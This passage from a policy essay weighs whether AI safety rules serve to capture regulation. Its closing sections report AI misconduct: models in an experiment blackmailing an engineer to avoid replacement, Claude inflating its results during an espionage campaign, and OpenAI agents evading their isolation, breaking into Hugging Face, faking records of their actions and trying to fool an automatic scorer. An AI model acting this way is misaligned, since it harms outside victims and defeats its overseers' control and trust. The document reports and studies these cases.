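Leading the Future raised about six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic gave. Most of this money therefore went to the side that opposes strict rules, which counts against the claim that the industry as a whole wants such rules to keep out small competitors. Sacks can answer that he accuses only some companies, and that a16z is defending its start-ups against them. But Meta is not a start-up, and it has spent heavily against state regulation.

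The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its early advertisements attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. The committee probably did not think that voters disliked AI safety laws, or it would have attacked him for sponsoring one.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is some evidence that it wants regulation, but the gift is too small to show that the company would give up much to get it. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the gift equaled a little over five hours of revenue.

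### How companies influence policy

Votes and donations are the visible part of lobbying. Wei and colleagues asked their 17 experts how AI companies influence policy in general, and the table shows how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct appeals | 13 |
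| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference because of prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The table counts interviews, so a channel that every expert has heard of will rank high even if it rarely changes a law. It still shows why bills and letters give an incomplete record. Gebru's complaint about existential risk is about agenda-setting, and a company can set an agenda without taking a position on a bill. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build their own technical expertise and that researchers get funding from independent sources.

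*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counted 249 instances of what they regard as capture. The most common kinds were influence over public debate and attempts to get around laws, including those on privacy, copyright and competition. The paper found that people most often defended this conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, the opposite of the argument Sacks accuses Anthropic of making. Its definition of capture is much wider than Stigler's, however, because a company that breaks a privacy law has not shaped that law for its own benefit.

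A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and campaign groups cited more research and law. This weakens the case for some scholars' fear that businesses gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

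This doesn't show that businesses had less influence. A regulator may give more weight to a one-page comment from OpenAI than to a university's comment with forty footnotes, and earlier research on other industries found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. The comments are public, but companies also lobby in private. *TIME* needed a freedom of information request to learn what OpenAI had told the Commission.

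### Which prediction fits which company

Meta and a16z have mostly opposed regulation openly, in line with their public statements. They don't claim to want strict safety rules, so they aren't using safety as cover. Google is a somewhat better fit for the prediction that companies use safety as cover. Hassabis says he would support a pause if others paused too, while Google has resisted state laws. But he doesn't run Google's lobbying, so he and the company's lobbyists may disagree.

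OpenAI's record up to the spring of 2026 is close to what Yew and Judge predict. It asked for rules when none were imminent, resisted the strictest bill and offered its own safety work as a reason for lighter treatment. Its call in September for mandatory regulation may be a real change, because the Hugging Face attack gave it a reason to reconsider. The change would be more convincing if OpenAI supported a bill that let a regulator stop one of its training runs.

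Anthropic's record comes closest to what we would expect from a sincere company. It supported regulation of itself when the other large developers mostly didn't, and opposed bills that would have freed it from state laws or lawsuits. It also accepted an exemption for small developers in SB 1047, which a company seeking protection from start-ups would have tried to remove. But many of the laws it supported required little more than it was already doing, and the draft bill it showed lawmakers was weaker than what Amodei publicly says he wants. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft after critics objected.

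## Whether the proposed rules favour large companies

The claim that AI safety rules favour large companies is weak when applied to California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which spare small developers most of the cost. It is stronger for a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026, which would cover models built with about a hundredth of the computing power that leading companies use. But many supporters of strict AI laws attacked that draft because they thought it would protect Anthropic from the government.

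### Fixed costs

If a law required developers to keep a safety plan and hire an auditor, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on compliance. One with $500 million would spend 1%, and one with $50 million would spend 10%. An exempt company would spend nothing, which would give it a small advantage over rivals that had to comply.

The $5 million figure is invented, because there seems to be no official estimate for a full set of frontier safety rules, but officials have estimated the cost of some parts. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report to it on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It expected no more than 15 companies to file reports, which would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or about $67,000 per company. A 2021 study for the European Commission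 estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk uses of AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with revenue of $50 million could afford either expense.

Outside evaluators could cost much more. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is worth about $200 million a year, which is roughly 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 but would be 40% of revenue for a company making $500 million a year. A smaller company would pay less because it would have fewer models and employees for evaluators to watch. Still, embedded evaluators probably matter far more than paperwork to the claim that the rules would favour large companies.

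Delays cost a large company more money but may do a start-up more harm. If a start-up has one model to sell and enough cash for twelve months, a two-month wait for approval uses up a sixth of the time it has left. Anthropic would keep selling its older models while it waited.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a New York State Senate essay defending state laws, argues that compliance costs are "trivial for trillion dollar companies" and that opponents don't bother to estimate them. The complaint about missing estimates is fair, but the point about trivial costs also supports Sacks's objection that large companies can absorb costs that would hurt a start-up.

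### How a compute threshold works

Lawmakers want to cover dangerous models, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. They use computing power as a substitute because a developer knows in advance how much it plans to use.

For most language models, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25 FLOP.

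A developer can expect about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each Nvidia H100 chip used in training. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million and 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run. Even with those expenses, a well-funded start-up can afford 10^25 FLOP, but very few companies can afford 10^27.

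Training compute is a crude measure of a model's capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It was one of the best open-weight models at the time, but it fell below even the European Union's threshold, the lowest in the table.

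| Law | Who bears the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, whatever their revenue | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, be able to shut the model down |
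| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed in 2025, amended in 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers | Hire independent auditors |

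The EU's training-compute threshold is ten times lower than those in California and New York, and it has no revenue test. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, so it already covered many models behind the frontier. A company can ask the Commission to exempt its model, but it needs lawyers and test results to do so. Of the laws discussed here that are in force, this one gives the most support to the claim that the rules favour large companies in effect.

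SB 53, by contrast, largely keeps the burden off smaller providers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that this was the aim. Amodei's claim that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue is nearly right. Such a company doesn't have to publish a safety plan, but if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, it still has to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

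Few companies could buy that much computing power without large revenue, so the exemption mostly helps well-funded startups that don't yet have a product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Under SB 53, it could train a model as large as Anthropic's with fewer legal duties than Anthropic has. Startups like this are the newcomers most likely to threaten Anthropic, so a company that wanted a law to shut out challengers would not want this exemption.

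A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. If the threshold is $500 million, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full cost of compliance at once. The company is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid a $5 million cost. But if the law also requires evaluators who cost $50 million, the company might prefer to sell itself to a larger one that already has them. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties over several years.

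### Open-weight models and the companies that adapt them

Most AI start-ups don't train a large model. Many take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own data. If a start-up fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 1 billion tokens, it uses 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of what the original developer used.

Lawmakers have mostly left alone companies that build on other developers' models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. SB 53 covers only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, enough computing power to exceed the law's threshold. In the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025,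 a company could also come under the law by spending more than $5 million to copy a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one. A start-up would have to deliberately spend a lot of money to trigger any of these rules.

The rules can still hurt fine-tuners by discouraging the developers who supply their models. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause a disaster, unless whoever modified the model had spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude and cut off a customer because it runs the model on servers it controls, but Meta can do neither once people have downloaded its model. A rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models therefore favours closed models over open ones.

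This is an advantage for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has little to do with size. Meta is much larger than either, and a small company that sold access to a closed model would get the same advantage. The start-ups would suffer indirectly, because they would lose a cheap supplier.

European law exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25, exceeded that limit. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes strong security standards to protect the weights of advanced models. A company that publishes its weights can no longer protect them, so legislators would have to exempt such companies or in effect forbid open releases above the law's threshold. Whether a bill favours closed models will depend heavily on that exemption.

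The chip export controls that Amodei also supports favour American companies over Chinese ones, whatever their size. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November he publicly backed three bills to tighten the controls, while lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. An American start-up that builds on Chinese open-weight models could lose from tighter controls even though no export rule applies to it.

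### What happened after Europe's privacy law

There is little evidence yet on how AI laws affect competition, but there is some on privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of almost every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the law's effects by tracking which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors.

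In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the large suppliers than the small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to the rest.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding up the results. Four companies with 25% each give 2,500. If the largest grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the total is 2,800, a rise of 12%. The 17% rise in a week was therefore large, but most of it had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

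Critics of AI regulation can fairly cite this as a case in which a rule meant to restrain large technology companies helped them, at least for a while. But the GDPR gave small suppliers no exemption like the one in SB 53, so the study is better evidence about laws that treat large and small companies alike.

It also points to a problem that an exemption wouldn't solve. The websites may have dropped small suppliers because they feared being blamed for a supplier's violation. A hospital could do the same with AI. If Anthropic has an auditor's report and an exempt start-up doesn't, the hospital's lawyers may choose Anthropic even though the start-up has broken no rule. The start-up could pay for an audit voluntarily, but then it would have the fixed cost that the exemption was supposed to remove.

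### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. In the essay that introduced it, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and drugs. He wanted compulsory tests, run by qualified outsiders, for every model above a compute threshold. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework would cover a company only if it trained very large models, as measured by compute, and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The research budget test closes the gap in SB 53, because it would cover a well-funded new company with no revenue. A start-up that spent $100 million on research and earned $50 million would have no duties under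 the framework.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a bill, the AEGIS Act, and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

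Getting a dangerous model off the market would then take several steps:

- The Commerce Department would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The department would write a detailed explanation of why nothing less than blocking the model would prevent the harm.
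- It would take this to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.
- The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, though states would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

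### Would a 10^25 FLOP line catch start-ups?

The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In a post the day after the leak, Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the threshold with the leading models, which use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

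Sacks is right that a training run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer at the frontier. At the chip prices used above, one costs about $14 million, and more companies will be able to pay for one each year. The threshold is ten times lower than that in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. A company that wanted only to regulate its closest rivals would have had no reason to lower the threshold.

If the aim is safety, there is a reason to lower the compute threshold, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. At the eight-month rate, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in October 2026 could therefore do roughly what one trained with 10^26 FLOP could do in summer 2024, when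 California was debating SB 1047.

Sacks and the safety researchers therefore want the threshold to move in opposite directions. A law meant to cover only the leading companies needs a threshold that rises as they use more computing power, whereas a law meant to cover every model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon needs one that falls as such models become cheaper. The second kind of law will eventually cover start-ups, even if legislators don't want to hurt them.

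Whether the draft keeps the financial floor could settle most of this dispute. If it does, a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget can train a model above 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under the draft. Otherwise, Sacks's objection is strong. Baker Botts describes the floor as part of the June framework and leaves open whether the draft includes it. Anthropic said that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, a critic of the draft, agreed that it closely matches the framework, in a post reprinted by Mowshowitz. These statements suggest that the floor survived, but neither mentions it.

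Sacks's word "eventually" makes sense because the $500 million floor is fixed, so more companies will cross it every year as the AI market grows. But a company that earns half a billion dollars a year from AI can pay for an audit, and few people would call it a start-up.

### The opposite objection

People who want stronger safety laws compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The act also requires outside evaluators.

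Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was itself a compromise with critics. The act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June as the Great American AI Act. LawAI called that version the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

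Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, first objects to Anthropic's draft letting evaluators certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require them to meet government standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete for customers by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his worry. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could choose and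 pay its own evaluator, as the other factories did with their auditors.

Bullock's objection and Sacks's partly undermine each other. If evaluators compete to sell cheap audits, the audits will do little to protect the public but will also keep few start-ups out of the market. An audit strict enough to satisfy Bullock would cost more, and then the financial floor would matter a lot. Paying for audits from a central fund, to which each company contributed in proportion to its revenue, would reduce both problems.

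Critics objected most harshly to the draft's rules on blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". In his reading, it would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because states would lose their power to suspend models and federal officials would face an extremely demanding test. He also complained that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That complaint is somewhat overstated, because the judge would reach this stage only after the department had argued that the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

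The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that someone will use a model within a year to release a disease that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the number in the test. But the evaluators have only found that the model could help with such an attack, not that anyone is planning one, so a judge could reasonably decide that no harm is imminent. The company, meanwhile, could show exactly how many millions of dollars it would lose each week.

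Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people or was useful mainly for fraud. This matters to anyone worried about present harms, but it is less of a problem than it sounds because victims could still sue and states could still pass laws on many other subjects.

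Hashim also complains that the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules, and Congress often takes years. That would suit companies of any size that expected the public to demand stricter rules later.

Critics of the draft acknowledged that some of its provisions were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its security requirements and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research. Bullock liked its rules on evaluators' access to information, and called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered.

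### Protection from whom?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government using rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to worry, since the Pentagon banned it in February 2026 and an export-control order in June forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock agreed that someone who took safety seriously might still limit an emergency power if they didn't trust the president to use it fairly.

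Sacks thinks the rules would raise costs for Anthropic's competitors, but the safety advocates think the rules would make Anthropic and every other large developer harder to stop. The second effect would help OpenAI as much as Anthropic. It would also help a start-up if its model became powerful enough for the government to want to block it, but in practice it would mostly help the few companies with models that powerful.

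Preemption doesn't clearly favour large companies over small ones. Suppose three states each required a different $2 million audit. A company with revenue of $600 million would spend 1% of it on the audits, while a company with revenue of $60 billion would spend 0.01%. Replacing the three audits with one federal audit would help the smaller company more, relative to its revenue. A company exempt from the audits would gain nothing, because it wasn't paying for any.

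### Anthropic's reply and what has changed since

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. He said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes most of the reply:

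- On state laws, Cimino said that preemption should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise its wording. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that developers can shut a model down.
- On blocking a model, he said that the power needed protection against abuse but that the test must not be so hard to meet that nobody ever uses it. He promised more discussion but no particular change.
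- On the $1 billion and 50-person test, he said that Anthropic had copied it from California law. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

His answer about California is accurate but incomplete. SB 53 uses those numbers to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may act. A high threshold does much less harm in a rule like SB 53's, because a company that plans for very large disasters will probably prevent some smaller ones too.

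Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that even in workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. He would let the government block a model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick appeal to a court. He noted that this is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June, but without any proper procedure.

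Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on any other agency suspending a model, which could well cover an order like the one in June. Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and the same could be said of the wording of the ban.

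Amodei's outline of 30 November is closer to what the critics wanted. On preemption, it clearly departs from the draft by setting a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. According to thezvi, he also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed every AI rule. Complying with the law would therefore give companies less protection from liability.

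| | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Must meet government standards | A government agency or licensed outside bodies |
| Blocking a model | A federal judge decides, at the department's request | The government can halt deployment | Regulators can block release, training or internal use |
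| State laws on frontier AI | Preempts many of them, and stops states from suspending models | Preempts many of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
| Updating the rules | Only Congress can tighten them | Gives regulators strong powers to write rules | An agency sets safety standards for each level of capability |

The outline is part of an essay, so it doesn't bind Anthropic's lobbyists, and a judge would apply the wording of a statute instead. Anthropic could show that it had changed its position by giving Congress a new draft that followed the outline, or by supporting someone else's stronger bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, which may give Anthropic that opportunity.

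The new outline could still favour large companies, because embedded evaluators are likely to be its most expensive requirement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the five principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the most advanced level. Congress would have to set a numerical threshold for "near". At 10^27 FLOP, with the June floor, the law would cover a handful of very rich companies. At 10^25 FLOP without the floor, a start-up that had spent $14 million on chips might have to host evaluators it couldn't afford.

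## Whether outsiders have confirmed the warnings

People outside the AI companies have confirmed that AI systems can carry out long, complicated cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. Nobody has confirmed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The claim that the companies' warnings are false is therefore wrong about some of the dangers, but these cases don't settle whether it is wrong about extinction.

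The cases differ in how much a reader has to trust a company. An evaluator invited by a company can check its account, but the company decides what the evaluator sees. A government body doesn't sell AI, though it usually needs the company's cooperation too. The victim of a break-in has its own records and no reason to make the intruder look impressive.

| Case | Who reported it first | Who checked it |
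|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Nobody in public |
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | Anthropic | Anyone can, because the code is public |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, 2026 | Anthropic | A British government institute |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and evaluators whom OpenAI invited |
| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, in an email to the agency concerned | The agency |

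### An espionage campaign on Anthropic's word

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group working for the Chinese state used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic said AI did 80 to 90% of the work, people stepped in for only a few decisions, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

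LeCun called this scaremongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, but security researchers had more specific complaints. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one, Daniel Card, calling the report "a marketing stunt". Another, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces attackers leave. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could.

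Beaumont's objection is sound. Security teams use such traces to search their own networks, so publishing them would have let outsiders check part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have had reasons to keep the traces secret, but it could have asked a government agency to confirm the main facts publicly.

The figure of 80 to 90% also depends on what one counts. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps, and an AI system does 900 routine scans while a person chooses the targets and handles everything difficult. The AI system has done 90% of the steps but much less than 90% of the skilled work.

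Anthropic wrote in the report that Claude often exaggerated its results during the attacks, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. It considered this an obstacle to fully automated attacks. The admission makes the report somewhat more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic's own product, but Anthropic is still the only source for the number of targets, the link to China and Claude's share of the work.

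### The blackmail experiment

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the results of a test in which the model played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

A month later, researchers from Anthropic, University College London and the Montreal institute Mila published a study that put 16 models in similar situations. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs of the main scenario. Models from every developer tested did something harmful in some cases.

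Sacks considers the study irresponsible. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times, and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" in the final scenario. He added that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild".

He is right that the scenario was contrived. The researchers deliberately left the model a choice between failing at its task and misbehaving. But if a carmaker tries 200 kinds of collision before finding one that makes the fuel tank explode, and the tank explodes in 96 of 100 repeats, the tank is dangerous. Neither the crash test nor the blackmail study measures how often drivers or real assistants would face such a situation.

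Sceptics also suspect that the model was only playing along with a story. To examine this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if it were play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain its behaviour.

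Some of the more careful criticism came from a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute. In a July 2025 paper, "Lessons from a Chimp", Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human motives into what they saw.

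Critics can also point to the timing, since the larger study came out on 20 June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium on state AI laws, a measure Anthropic opposed. But Anthropic had already published the first result in the new model's safety document, where readers would expect it. The timing also matters less here than it would for the espionage report, because anyone who distrusts Anthropic can download the code and repeat the experiment.

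### A British government test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. OpenAI had said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019, which critics still call a publicity stunt. This time the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability and published the results.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required finding and using a weakness in a computer system. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged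 16.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. A second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, is better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, after the older version and every other model had failed.

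The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It had also told the model to attack, so the tests measured the model's ability to attack, not whether it would do so unprompted.

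Even so, the results are much harder to dismiss than a press release. The institute needed access to an unreleased model, but it set its own tasks and published the model's failures as well as its successes. Its staff had also criticized alarming research in the paper about apes.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute shortened its estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the first rate would multiply ability by 8 and the second by about 34. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend, but it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

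### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had reported the attack to the police. The company had found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the models it offers to the public. It did not know which model had driven the agents, so it is very unlikely to have been promoting one.

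OpenAI reports that it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison drew up a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. He reports that the company found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

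OpenAI's staff had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents later ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to one group of servers.

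OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate why the agents had behaved this way. Two worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and read, or had software read, about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Their main findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

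- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
- At least 20% of the agents were interested in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small trials.

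Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack as the instructions require. Sacks had objected that the blackmail study left the models no reasonable alternative, but OpenAI accidentally put many agents in a similar position. They could have reported that the task was impossible, but hundreds broke into another company's computers instead.

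*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and his colleagues, who investigated the attack, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution worth stealing. The investigators' explanation is probably better, because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not.

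Neither explanation involves a wish to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it asked for a simulation of the result. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed.

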